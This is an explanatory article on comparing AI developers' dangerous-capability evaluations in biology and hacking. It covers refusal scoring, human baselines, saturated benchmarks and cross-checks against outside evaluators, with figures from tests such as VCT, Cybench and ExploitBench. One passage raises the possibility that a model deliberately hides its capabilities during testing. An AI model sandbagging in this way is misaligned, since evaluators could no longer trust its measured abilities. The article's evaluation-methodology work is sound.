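The tacit knowledge test has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical know-how that is hard to find in print. Astra's scores correspond to 38 right answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. Astra was well below the threshold if refusals counted as wrong, and above it under either of the other scoring rules. OpenAI cautiously treated Astra as having passed the threshold.

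Counting refusals as successes is a sensible precaution when a company is deciding on safeguards, but the resulting adjusted scores are a poor way to compare models, because more refusals raise a model's score. A model that refused everything would get 100%. OpenAI acknowledged the problem and attributed the large jumps in some of Astra's adjusted scores mostly to safety training.

The similar names could also mislead someone comparing testers' results. SecureBio gave Astra a refusal-corrected score of 57.8% on the VCT, about five points below OpenAI's refusal-adjusted 63.1%. Excluding refusals from both scores removes a little over half of that gap.

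Adjusted scores can still show that refusals don't fully explain a gap between two models. Even if Astra had correctly answered every VCT question it refused, it would have scored below Grok 4.6's 67.4%, so refusals alone can't account for Grok's lead.

### The case for publishing both results

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should test each model with and without its safeguards and report both results. The result without safeguards matters because attackers can sometimes get past them or steal the model. The other result shows how well the safeguards work against the attacks testers have tried.

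One study illustrated the difference between ability and safeguards with four models. It estimated ability using about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions from WMDP, which the models almost never refused. It then turned some of those questions into 39 openly dangerous requests to measure safeguards.

| Model | Chemistry questions right | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
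| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

GPT-4o and o1 have similar ability scores, but o1's refusal score is closer to those of Claude and Gemini. If 60% on the chemistry questions were unacceptably high, GPT-4o would need stronger safeguards before release, but o1 might be safe to offer online as long as OpenAI protected the model from theft. Readers need both scores to see this difference. The refusal figures are rough because they come from only 39 requests, and Bowen and colleagues don't present them as a verdict on the four models.

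SecureBio's work on GPT-5.6 Sol is a more recent example. Sol set records on three of the four knowledge tests, but after its limited release it refused only 66% of high-risk biology prompts, compared with over 90% for the best models. It responded correctly to 99% of harmless prompts. Sol's relatively weak refusals could not be inferred from its knowledge scores.

It is useful to test both what a model can do and what it refuses to do, even when one result seems enough. If a model can't do anything dangerous, its refusals hardly matter, and if it refuses reliably, its ability may not matter either. But Bowen and colleagues argue that developers still need the missing result for planning, because refusals that seem unnecessary today will have to protect a stronger model later. The case for having both results is even stronger when comparing developers, because a company that publishes only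 what its model can do can't be compared with one that publishes only what its product will do.

The security objection is more serious. A helpful-only model would be valuable to a thief, and some companies would have to create one just for testing. Bowen and colleagues recommend strict security and limited access, which reduce the danger but don't remove it. The objection applies less to companies like OpenAI that already build such models. Other companies could instead publish a refusal-corrected score with their refusal rate, which is nearly as good as testing a helpful-only model when refusals are rare.

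Critics also point out that capability scores show only the minimum a model can do, and that a model might deliberately hide what it can do. Bowen and colleagues accept both points and recommend leaving a safety margin and testing separately for deception. When publishing the details would be hazardous, they would let companies report publicly only whether a model crossed a threshold, and give the full results to a government body. That would help regulators, but outside readers would have no scores to compare.

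### Who publishes both

In March 2025, Bowen and colleagues singled out OpenAI's card for o1 as a good example of reporting both. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" model without saying how often it refused. Meta described some cyber tests as "without guardrails" although the models still refused some requests. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the model with safeguards, and DeepSeek and Alibaba reported neither kind of result for dangerous capabilities. The more recent cards look like this:

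| Developer and model | Without safeguards, or with fewer | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (Sept 2026) | Helpful-only scores on several tests for the Critical biology threshold | Ordinary scores on the same tests, plus separate tests of refusals |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (Sept 2026) | Risk tests on Mythos | Some general scores for Fable, but no hacking scores |
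| xAI, Grok 4.6 (Aug 2026) | Tests with production safeguards off | Not checked |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, newest models | Not checked | Not checked |

OpenAI comes closest to the proposal, but it didn't report scores for its helpful-only version of Astra on the four tests for the High threshold, where refusals mattered most. Giving that version the 16 tacit knowledge questions that the ordinary model refused would have replaced a range of 63% to 90% with something close to a single score.

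## Checking what the human baselines measure

In its card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI reports two human baselines for its written-answer version of ProtocolQA. The PhD scientists who took the test had a median score of 42% and a "consensus" score of 54%, so a model that scored 48% would be above expert level by the first baseline and below it by the second. The card doesn't define "consensus", but it is presumably the score of the answers that the scientists agreed on as a group.

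"Above expert level" can mean very different things, depending on who the experts were, which questions they answered, how much time and help they had, and which of their scores the developer quotes. These are some of the baselines that developers use:

| Test | People | Task | Figure quoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Expert virologists | Questions from their own specialties, with internet access | Average of 22.1% |
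| ProtocolQA, written answers | 19 PhD scientists | Finding the mistake in a published procedure | Median of 42%, consensus of 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | PhD experts, number not given | Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 80th percentile of 63%, consensus of 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 12 PhD experts | Finding the mistake in an unpublished procedure | 80th percentile of 36.4% |
| Cybench | Teams in four hacking competitions | Solving the challenge during the contest | Fastest team's time |
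| METR time horizon | People with relevant expertise | Completing an unfamiliar task | Time taken to succeed |

A baseline from a small group can depend on very few people. With 12 experts, the 80th percentile lies between the third- and fourth-best scores, so replacing one strong participant could noticeably change the TroubleshootingBench baseline.

### The virologists' 22.1%

Each virologist answered only the VCT questions that SecureBio had matched to their specialties, while models take the whole test. This favours the virologists, who would presumably do worse on methods they had never used.

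To compare them more fairly, SecureBio also scored each model on the same questions that each virologist had answered. The model's percentile is the share of virologists it beat in these separate contests. Here is an invented example with five virologists:

| Virologist's specialty | Virologist's score | Model's score on the same questions |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 30% | 50% |
| Microscopy | 20% | 40% |
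| Cloning | 10% | 30% |
| Animal studies | 15% | 35% |
| Measuring virus levels | 35% | 25% |
| Average | 22% | 36% |

The model beats four of the five virologists, so it outperforms 80% of them. Beating those four by one point each would give the same percentile, so the percentile doesn't show the size of the model's lead. Individual comparisons can also be noisy. If a virologist answered only ten questions and scored about 22%, the standard error of that score would be 13 points.

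A model can score well above the average expert and still do worse than many specialists. In SecureBio's 2025 results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% on the whole test, 11.5 points above the virologists' average, but about a quarter of the virologists did at least as well as Claude on questions in their own fields. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the virologists in their own fields, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and outperformed 81%.

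The low human average doesn't mean virologists fail at most of their work. SecureBio's answer key is what a few virologists agreed on, and another virologist may have a defensible reason to disagree. In a real laboratory, a virologist who was stuck would also ask colleagues. For that reason, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, gave SecureBio $37,000 in March 2025 to measure how experts do on the VCT as a group. A group would probably score higher, as OpenAI's scientists apparently did on ProtocolQA.

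The virologists SecureBio asked about their work also said they didn't use AI models. Experts who now consult one every day might do much better, so the baseline is best read as a measure of how virologists perform without AI.

### Why the baseline changes

In December 2026, SecureBio published a chart of VCT scores with an expert baseline of 21.6% instead of 22.1%. The accompanying post doesn't explain the change, but it refers to "median human expert baselines", so 21.6% may be the median and 22.1% the mean. SecureBio might also have recalculated the figure after correcting or removing some questions. The half-point difference hardly matters when the best models score around 60%, but a reader who copies the baseline should record its date and the test version.

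OpenAI calls 22.1% the median, while SecureBio calls it the average. Which one it is can affect whether a model appears to beat the experts. If five experts score 5%, 8%, 10%, 12% and 45%, their median is 10% and their average is 16%, so a model that scores 14% is above the median but below the average.

The baseline also depends on the set of questions. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a new model whose weights anyone can download, gives an expert score of 21.1% on the 107 text-only questions of VCT-v2. Reflection AI sensibly compared this with Beam's score on the same 107 questions. It also quoted human reference points for three other SecureBio tests:

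| Test | Human reference point | Relation to the experts' scores | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT-v2, text only | 21.1% | Experts' score; mean or median not stated | 52% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31% | Above the median | 61% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33% | Above the median | 48.5% |
| World Class Biology | 14% | Above the mean | 37.9% |

Beam leads experts by 30 points on the pathogen test and by 24 on World Class Biology. The two expert baselines use different statistics, and the tests differ in difficulty and format, so the larger lead on the pathogen test does not establish that Beam is further ahead of experts in that subject.

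A large lead over experts is also weak evidence of what a novice could do with the model. Reflection AI gave 20 people without scientific training five hours to plan on paper how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Half used Beam and half used Kimi K3. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero, although both models had scored more than twice as high as the experts on VCT-v2. The trial was too small to establish how much the models help, and it involved only one virus. But the result is a good reason not to assume that a model that outscores virologists can give anyone a virologist's abilities.

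### Human and model scores from different formats

Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's biology scores with those of earlier Gemini models but gave no human scores. Readers could see that Gemini had improved but not whether it had reached expert level. Reed and colleagues redrew Google's chart with human scores from other publications. Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and roughly the same on the other three.

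The omission matters because the chart looked much less worrying without human scores. It isn't evidence that Google meant to hide anything, since the company published the model scores and anyone could look up the human results, as Reed and colleagues did. But because the human results were so easy to find, Google could have included them with very little work.

The redrawn chart has a flaw of its own, which Reed and colleagues point out. It sets the virologists' scores from the stricter answer format beside Gemini's scores from the easier one. The figures for OpenAI's o3 show how much such a mismatch can matter:

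| Format | o3 | Experts | o3's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pick one answer | 59% | 40% | 19 points |
| Both select all correct answers | 43.8% | 22.1% | 22 points |
| o3 picks one, experts select all | 59% | 22.1% | 37 points |

The two matched comparisons give o3 nearly the same lead, and the mismatched one makes that lead at least 15 points larger. Gemini still outscored the average virologist when SecureBio tested it in the harder format, so the mismatch accounts for only part of Gemini's lead.

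The same problem may affect later OpenAI cards. The GPT-5.4 card, published in March 2026, says OpenAI used a "multi-select format", which fits the 22.1% baseline it quotes. The GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 cards quote the same baseline but don't say how many answers the model had to select on the virology test. If those models had to pick only one, their scores should be compared with 40% instead.

### Two baselines for ProtocolQA

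LAB-Bench reports human scores for the original multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA, while OpenAI's 42% and 54% are for written answers. LAB-Bench's scores would be too high a standard for a model taking OpenAI's version, because people can guess from a list of options. Someone who knew the answers to 42% of the questions and guessed the rest from four options would score 56.5% on average, which is higher than OpenAI's consensus figure.

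In the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI noted that every model scored below both the median and the consensus, but by the GPT-5.5 card it was comparing models only with the consensus of 54%. GPT-6 Astra later scored just below the median scientist when refusals were marked wrong and just above when they were left out. A reader who knew only the 54% figure would think Astra was still well short of expert level.

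The higher standard is defensible because a careful group may represent a well-organised attacker better than one scientist working alone. But a developer that switches to it from a lower one can keep reporting "below experts" after its models have passed the typical expert. Quoting both figures would avoid the problem.

*LABBench2* (2026) describes the newest version of ProtocolQA, in which the model must name a single important error and some of the procedures come from experts' unpublished work. Neither set of older human scores applies to this version, so it needs another baseline. *LABBench2* also repeats a warning about the human scores for LAB-Bench's cloning tasks, on which models had already passed the human level.

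### Human times on Cybench and METR's tasks

For each Cybench challenge, Zhang and colleagues recorded how long the first team took to solve it in the original competition. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Cybench has no human percentage score to compare with a model's.

The first team to finish is far from typical. Seventeen of the 40 challenges come from a contest with 4,493 teams, and the smallest of the four contests had about 500. A challenge that took the fastest of thousands of teams 11 minutes could take an ordinary professional hours. The fastest time also tends to be shorter in a larger contest, so two challenges from different contests may not be equally hard even if their fastest times match.

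Every challenge has a first solver, so the competitors collectively solved all 40, though any single team may not have. Claude Mythos Preview solved all the Cybench challenges it was given, so it matched the best team on each one, though not necessarily in speed. The result doesn't show how many teams it would have beaten.

The times are still useful for ranking the challenges by difficulty. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models in 2024. None solved a challenge without guidance that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes, and most attempts at the quicker challenges succeeded.

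For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR timed people with relevant expertise on RE-Bench, the larger HCAST collection of software tasks, and 66 shorter tasks. *BRIDGE* (2026), which proposes a way to predict human times from models' results, notes that these people had no prior context for the particular tasks, so they were more like skilled contractors on their first day than employees who already knew the code.

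Whether the human baseliners already know the code affects the headline figure. METR estimated o3's time horizon at about 110 minutes. If people who knew the code would have finished every task in a quarter of the time, the same model results would give a horizon of less than half an hour. Both figures would be legitimate, but only the 110-minute figure describes work that is new to the person doing it.

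METR also defines a task's length as the time a professional takes to complete it successfully, according to Nguyen and Fithian. Suppose two people finish a task in three and five hours, and two others give up after eight. The average of the successful times is four hours, although half the people failed. A model that succeeds on this task half the time matches the people's success rate, even though 50% sounds poor.

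An 11-minute Cybench challenge and an 11-minute METR task can't be treated as equally hard, because the Cybench time comes from the fastest of hundreds or thousands of teams and the METR time comes from a competent newcomer. If one developer reports that its model solved "one-hour" hacking challenges and another reports a one-hour time horizon, the first model has probably done something that an ordinary professional would find much harder.

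### What to ask about a human baseline

Human baselines are often poorly reported outside dangerous-capability tests too. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on tests for models that interpret images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the people tested.

Kevin Wei and colleagues argued for better studies and fuller reporting in a 2025 workshop paper, *Model evaluations need rigorous and transparent human baselines*, and have published a checklist for designing, running and reporting human baselines. A second checklist, McCaslin and colleagues' *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), covers chemical and biological tests. Under STREAM, developers should report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and the conditions and resources they had. Developers should also explain any difference between the human test and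 the model's test, and justify using a different statistic for each. A developer with no human baseline should say why and offer another point of comparison.

A reader can manage with less than that. Before setting two developers' expert comparisons side by side, the reader needs to know, for each one:

- how many people took part and what they were qualified in
- whether they answered the same questions as the model, in the same format
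- how long they had, and whether they could use the internet, AI or colleagues
- whether the figure is a mean, a median, a percentile, a group's score or the best result.

If the two developers ran the same test under the same conditions, the reader can compare the models' scores directly. The human baseline matters most when the tests differ, but then it supports only rough conclusions. A model that beats the median specialist on one test and a model that falls short of a group's consensus on another may be equally capable. To find out, someone would have to give both models the same test, or at least give the same experts both tests and report each model's percentile among them.

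## Allowing for tests that are too easy or too hard

Two models that take the same test under the same conditions can still tie because the tasks are too easy or too hard for both of them. If both models always solve 36 of a test's 40 tasks, only the other four can separate them, so their scores can differ by at most 10 percentage points (4/40), however different the models are. Such a test is close to saturation, the point at which scores reach its practical maximum. A test that is too hard has the same problem, called a floor effect. If both models always fail 38 of the 40 tasks, their scores can differ by at most 5 percentage points.

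Even the full 10-point gap would be weak evidence. If two equally good models got different results on each of the four remaining tasks, there would still be a one in eight chance that the same model solved all four.

A score near 50% doesn't rule the problem out, because every model would score 50% on a test made up of 20 trivial tasks and 20 impossible ones. Real tests often contain many questions that don't help tell models apart. *MMGist* (2026), a study of 18 tests that combine images and text, ran 12 models on 23,250 questions and found that the models averaged more than 90% on almost half of them.

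### How Cybench stopped separating Claude models

Anthropic's Cybench scores rose from 60% to 100% in a little over six months. The table has two columns because Anthropic restated its scores in April 2026, when it corrected some grading errors and cut the test from 37 challenges to 35.

| Model | Original score (37 challenges) | Restated score (35 challenges) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | Not restated |
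| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 100% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Not tested | 100% |

Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both score 100%, but Mythos Preview is much better at hacking. It led Opus 4.6 by 16 points on CyberGym. In a separate test on the Firefox browser, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could use four flaws to run its own code, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably.

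When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, it wrote that it could "no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression" in cybersecurity. In April it wrote that Cybench was "no longer sufficiently informative" about the strongest models. Anthropic was right in February that Cybench was saturated, but it was premature to say the same of CyberGym, on which Opus 4.6 had scored only 66%. Mythos Preview scored 83% on CyberGym two months later.

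A test also saturates sooner when a developer counts several attempts. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 both solved every challenge when given 30 attempts at each, but scored 90% and 93% on a single attempt.

Those single-attempt scores left a little apparent room for improvement, at least part of which came from the grading errors. If the 35 challenges were all among the original 37, dropping two that Opus 4.6 always failed would have raised its score from 93% to only about 98%.

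### ExploitBench and the newer flaws

Saturated tests also confused comparisons between companies. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined why some people thought OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. Some had used results from an early version of Mythos Preview, and many of the tests they relied on were close to saturated. The difference between the two models became clear on two newer tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

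*ExploitBench* (2026) introduced the first of these in May. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The grader runs each attack several times, with the computer's memory arranged differently each time, so a model can't pass by hard-coding memory addresses. About four months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%.

OpenAI then tested Astra on 20 serious V8 flaws from June to August 2026. OpenAI gives these results in its launch announcement:

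| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% | 21.5 points |
| Newer flaws | 5.5% | 39.0% | 33.5 points |
| Newer flaws, with fewer limits on Sol | 11.5% | 39.0% | 27.5 points |

On ExploitBench, Astra could not have led Sol by more than 21.5 points, because Sol's score was already that close to the maximum. The newer test left more room for higher scores and shows a larger gap. OpenAI says the 5.5% was an artifact of a limit of 300 turns per attempt, so 27.5 points is the fairer figure for the gap. The announcement's 39.0% is also higher than the 31.5% in Astra's system card, possibly because it is the best result at any level of reasoning effort.

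Astra's drop from 100% to 39.0% should not all be attributed to contamination. ExploitBench uses flaws that are known or strongly suspected to let an attacker take control, and OpenAI warns that some of the flaws in the newer test may not. Astra's ExploitBench score also combines five attempts at each flaw, while its score on the newer test is presumably an average over attempts, since 39.0% of 20 flaws is 7.8, which is not a whole number.

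### Ceilings below 100%

Wrong answer keys and broken tasks can put a test's real maximum well below 100%. If every correct answer is marked wrong on a share d of the tasks, a perfect model scores 1 − d. Gaps between models shrink by the same factor, so if a fifth of the tasks are broken in this way, a 30-point gap on the sound tasks appears as 24 points on the whole test.

These errors are common even in prestigious tests. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviews 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and finds that 16 had reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible. A perfect physicist would therefore have scored about 84% on those 99. A much higher score would suggest that a model had seen the answers before, because that is the easiest way to match a wrong one.

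Epoch AI estimates the highest achievable score on two of the hacking tests. It puts CyberGym's at 95%, because about 5% of the flaws have descriptions that are too vague. For ExploitGym it uses 65%, since the test's creators think only 60–70% of the flaws allow the full attack a model needs to pass. As a share of that maximum, Astra's 42.4% on ExploitGym becomes about 65% and Sol's 30.3% becomes about 47%, which widens the gap between them from 12 points to 19.

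CyberGym's real ceiling may be lower still. Epoch AI suspects that the test is essentially saturated, partly because the instructions don't make clear that the model must use the flaw it was told about. If any flaw counts, the strongest models can crash the software more than 95% of the time. The test's ceiling could therefore explain why Mythos Preview (83%), GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6%) and Grok 4.6 (79.7%) scored so close together, even if their abilities differ. A similar ceiling was one suggested explanation for the 59% tie between o1 and o3 in virology.

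The obvious place to look for broken tasks is among those that no model solves. *MMGist* identified 695 questions that all 12 models failed and confirmed defects in 27.8% of them, or about 193. The other 500 or so may simply be hard. The SOP challenge in Cybench may also be hard rather than broken. None of the eight models that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2024 earned any credit on it, although at least one human team had solved it in competition.

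A question may also be faulty if strong models fail it and weak ones pass. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) shows that if a test measures one underlying ability, models that do better overall should not do worse on any sound question, so questions that break this pattern are more likely to be invalid. The answer key may be wrong, or, as *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) notes, the question may reward something other than the intended skill, such as familiarity with an odd format. These methods only flag questions for people to check. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that the flagging improves as a wider variety of models takes the test, so it is worth repeating when new models come out.

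### When both models score near zero

Irregular's tests of Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol range from very easy for both models to impossible for both. FrontierCyber, the largest of them, sets 226 challenges against real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular reports these success rates:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
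| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% | 22 points |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% | 15 points |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% | 49 points |
| Short tasks, network attacks | 94% | 100% | 6 points |
| Short tasks, evading detection | 51% | 52% | 1 point |

If Irregular had published only the Elite results, Astra would have looked no more dangerous than Sol, even though Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges overall and Sol solved 34. The one-point gap on evading detection is better evidence that the models are similar, because both had room to do better or worse, but it comes from only a few tasks. The difficulty labels are predictions and are sometimes wrong, since Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones.

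A floor effect can make two companies' models look equally safe. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of long hacking tasks, Meta's Muse Spark and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro both scored 0%, while Claude Mythos 5 scored 36.7%. Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that the companies' scores are comparable, so readers can conclude that both models were behind Mythos 5, but not that they were equal to each other.

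A model that can sometimes complete a task may still score zero through bad luck. With a 20% chance of success on each attempt, it would fail ten independent attempts in a row about 11% of the time. A score of zero also doesn't show how close the model came to succeeding. Suppose an attack takes ten steps. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete the attack about once in a thousand attempts, and a model that gets each step right 70% of the time will complete it about 3% of the time. Both would usually score zero on a short test, but the second model needs much less improvement to become dangerous. If better tools raised its success rate to 90% per step, it would complete the attack about 35% of the time.

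Near-zero scores can still be useful to a developer that only needs to know whether its model can do something specific under good test conditions, but they can't be used to rank models. Partial credit helps with ranking, which is why AISI counts how many steps of a simulated network attack each model completes. On one of its networks, Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts and every other model finished in none, so the completion rate can't be used to rank the others.

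### Harder tests and results for each task

Developers usually respond to saturation with a harder test, but replacing a test breaks the series of scores. For example, OpenAI changed the set-up of its hacking-competition test between o3 and GPT-5, so Epoch AI had to treat the results as coming from two different tests. A developer can link the old and new scores by running an older model on the new test, as OpenAI did when it tested Sol on the newer V8 flaws.

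Harder tests are also expensive and may themselves become too easy. After testing Mythos Preview, UK AISI warned that simulated networks without defences would soon fail to separate the best hacking models, and planned to add active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. A test hard enough for the strongest developer's models may leave all the others at the bottom of the scale, as CyScenarioBench did with Muse Spark and Gemini 3 Pro. Tests that cover a wide range of difficulty are therefore more useful for comparing companies than tests with only the hardest tasks available.

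Publishing results for each task takes much less work. Two models that each score 90% on 40 tasks may have failed the same four tasks, or each may have failed four that the other solved. In the second case, the models differ on eight tasks, and the published results let readers see what kind of task each model is better at. A table of passes and failures would also reveal defective tasks, and would be almost useless to an attacker.

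### Putting models and tasks on one scale

Item response models estimate how able each model is and how difficult each task is, using the same scale for both. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, a model with ability a solves a task of difficulty d with probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance. The formula also shows why equal improvements look unequal near the ends of a test. If all the tasks are equally difficult, one extra unit of ability has these effects:

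| Score before | Score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 1.7 points |
| 50% | 73.1% | 23.1 points |
| 95% | 98.1% | 3.1 points |
| 99% | 99.6% | 0.6 points |

Because the method estimates the difficulty of each task, it can compare models that took different tests, as long as enough other models took overlapping sets of tests. Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking tests this way, treating each test as a single task. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. These estimates are very uncertain, with 90% ranges of 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5.

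The method can't recover information that the tests didn't collect. If a model solves every task, the results put a lower limit on its ability but no upper limit. Anthropic ran into this problem when it fitted a similar index to about 300 models and hundreds of tests. Most of the tests were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its estimated ability was very uncertain. Anthropic also found that the estimate depended on which tests it included, which would give a developer some room to choose tests that produce the result it wants.

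The index has two further drawbacks. Using a single scale means treating hacking as roughly one skill, although a model may be excellent at attacking browsers and mediocre at attacking networks. Any differences in how companies produced their scores also affect the index. Epoch AI took several of its figures from developers' own system cards, so a model that its developer tested poorly will look less capable on the index too.

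### Measuring consistency as well as peak ability

A test on which most models succeed can still separate them if the tester measures how reliably they succeed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

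For one question with c correct answers in n attempts, the chance that k attempts chosen at random are all correct is C(c, k)/C(n, k). A model that gets five of six right therefore scores only 33% when k is 4. The strictest measure requires four correct answers to each of the four questions in a family, or 16 in all. It changes the comparison between two leading models a great deal:

| Measure | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gap |
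|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of 16 answers correct | 99.3% | 100% | 0.7 points |
| A single answer correct | 91.2% | 97.8% | 6.6 points |
| All 16 answers correct | 63.0% | 92.4% | 29.4 points |

The strict measure magnifies random error as well as the gap between the two models. Its margins of error are nearly three times as wide as those for single answers, but the gap is more than four times as large, so it separates the models better, though not four times as well. Refusals also have a larger effect on this measure, accounting for 4.4 points of Opus 5.5's shortfall.

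Faulty questions can also make a test too hard, because one wrong answer key makes a whole family of question variants impossible to pass. Kelly and colleagues removed 115 of 251 families after checking for ambiguous questions, wrong answers and variants that changed the task. In one of the remaining families, 15 of the 18 models still failed the same variant.

These were everyday tasks. For dangerous tasks, peak ability matters most when an attacker can keep trying unnoticed. Consistency matters more in a long attack where one mistake could alert the defenders. Measuring consistency requires several attempts at every task, which takes few resources for multiple-choice questions but a great many for attacks that run for a day or more. Cybench would still have been too easy with this measure, because Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview solved essentially every challenge on every attempt.

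## Checking developers' figures against outside measurements

If an outside evaluator has given several companies' models the same test under the same settings, readers can use its scores to estimate how much of the gap between two developers' reported scores comes from the models and how much from the way each developer tested its own models.

### Subtracting an outside score

The reader first looks for a uniform run that includes both models, and checks that it used the same version and format of the test as the developers did. The next step is to subtract each model's outside score from its developer-reported score and compare the two differences. In this invented example, the developers' scores are 14 points apart:

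| Developer | Developer-reported score | Outside score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 55% | +5 |
| B | 46% | 50% | −4 |

The outside scores are only 5 points apart. The other 9 points, from +5 to −4, come from how the developers measured.

The difference between a developer's score and an outside evaluator's score means little for one model alone, because an evaluator with a poor scaffold will score every model too low and make every developer seem to overstate its model's ability. Suppose a model's ability contributes a points to its score, the developer's methods add r and the evaluator's methods add e. Subtracting the outside score from the developer's score leaves r − e. If e is the same for two models, subtracting one model's difference from the other's removes e and leaves only the difference between the effects of the two developers' methods.

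Small differences between developers' scores and outside measurements may be due to chance. In April 2026, SecureBio ran a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 on the VCT at least ten times and reported a score of 52.0% ± 0.3%. If that margin is a standard error from ten runs, a single run would have a standard error of about 1 point (0.3 × √10). The 3-point standard error given earlier for a 322-question test mostly doesn't apply here, because the developer and the evaluator use the same questions. If two developers each ran the test once and the evaluator ran it ten times per model, the gap between the two developers' differences from the evaluator would have a standard error of about 1.5 points. A gap under 3 points therefore deserves little attention.

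Few real examples of these checks exist. With refusals left out of both scores, OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Astra on the VCT is 2.4 points above SecureBio's. For o3, OpenAI's figure was 15 points higher, but OpenAI had used the easier answer format, so a reader who didn't account for the formats would wrongly accuse it of exaggerating. Anthropic's score for Claude Sonnet 3.6 on part of RE-Bench was 0.30 below METR's. In each case, a reader comparing developers still needs a matching pair of scores from another developer.

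### Where to find uniform runs

Lennart Justen's *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks*, published in May 2025, covers 27 models on eight biology tests, with ten runs of each. Justen used only the text questions from the VCT, so those scores can be compared only with other text-only scores. The study is also too old to include any current model.

SecureBio's dashboard is more useful now. It covers nine companies' models over more than three years, and SecureBio computes the scores with one standardized pipeline and identical configurations. These are some of its VCT scores for OpenAI models, all on the full test with images:

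| Model | Date | SecureBio's score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release version | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 57.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | About 61% |

SecureBio measured a 14-point rise in scores from o3 to GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI's published scores fell from 59% to 55.8% because the company changed the answer format and counted Astra's refusals as wrong.

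Subtraction is harder in cybersecurity and autonomy, where outside evaluators mostly use tests that developers don't run themselves:

| Evaluator | What it measures | Obstacle to subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Attacks on simulated company networks | Developers have no scores of their own on these networks |
| Irregular | Private sets of hacking tasks | Developers quote Irregular's results instead of producing their own |
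| METR | Time horizons, and RE-Bench in earlier work | Developers rarely publish time horizons they measured themselves |
| Epoch AI | An index of hacking ability based on about 15 tests | The index includes developers' own figures, so the check would be partly circular |

CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, compared DeepSeek's models with American ones in 2025. But DeepSeek had published no dangerous-capability scores of its own when Bowen and colleagues looked that March, so there were no developer figures to compare with CAISI's.

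An outside test can still check how the models rank, even if no developer runs it. If developer A reports a much lower hacking score than developer B, but A's model does better on AISI's networks, A may have tested its model badly, or the two tests may measure different skills. An evaluator's report may cover only one company's models, as Irregular's did when it compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. That report omits the reasoning effort and the time allowed, so another evaluator couldn't reproduce the settings for a rival's model.

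### Grok 4.6's virology score

In August 2026 xAI reported 67.4% on the VCT for Grok 4.6. The best scores on the chart SecureBio published that December are about 62%. Before treating Grok as the strongest model in virology, a reader should look at how xAI's scores have changed from card to card:

| xAI's card | Model and score | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Grok 4: 60% through the API, 71% on the web | Text only |
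| November 2025 | Grok 4: 60%; Grok 4.1: 61% | Text only |
| April 2026 | Grok 4: 55%; Grok 4.20: 54% | Not stated |
| July 2026 | Grok 4.5: 65.5% | "Multimodal" |
| August 2026 | Grok 4.6: 67.4% | "Multimodal" |

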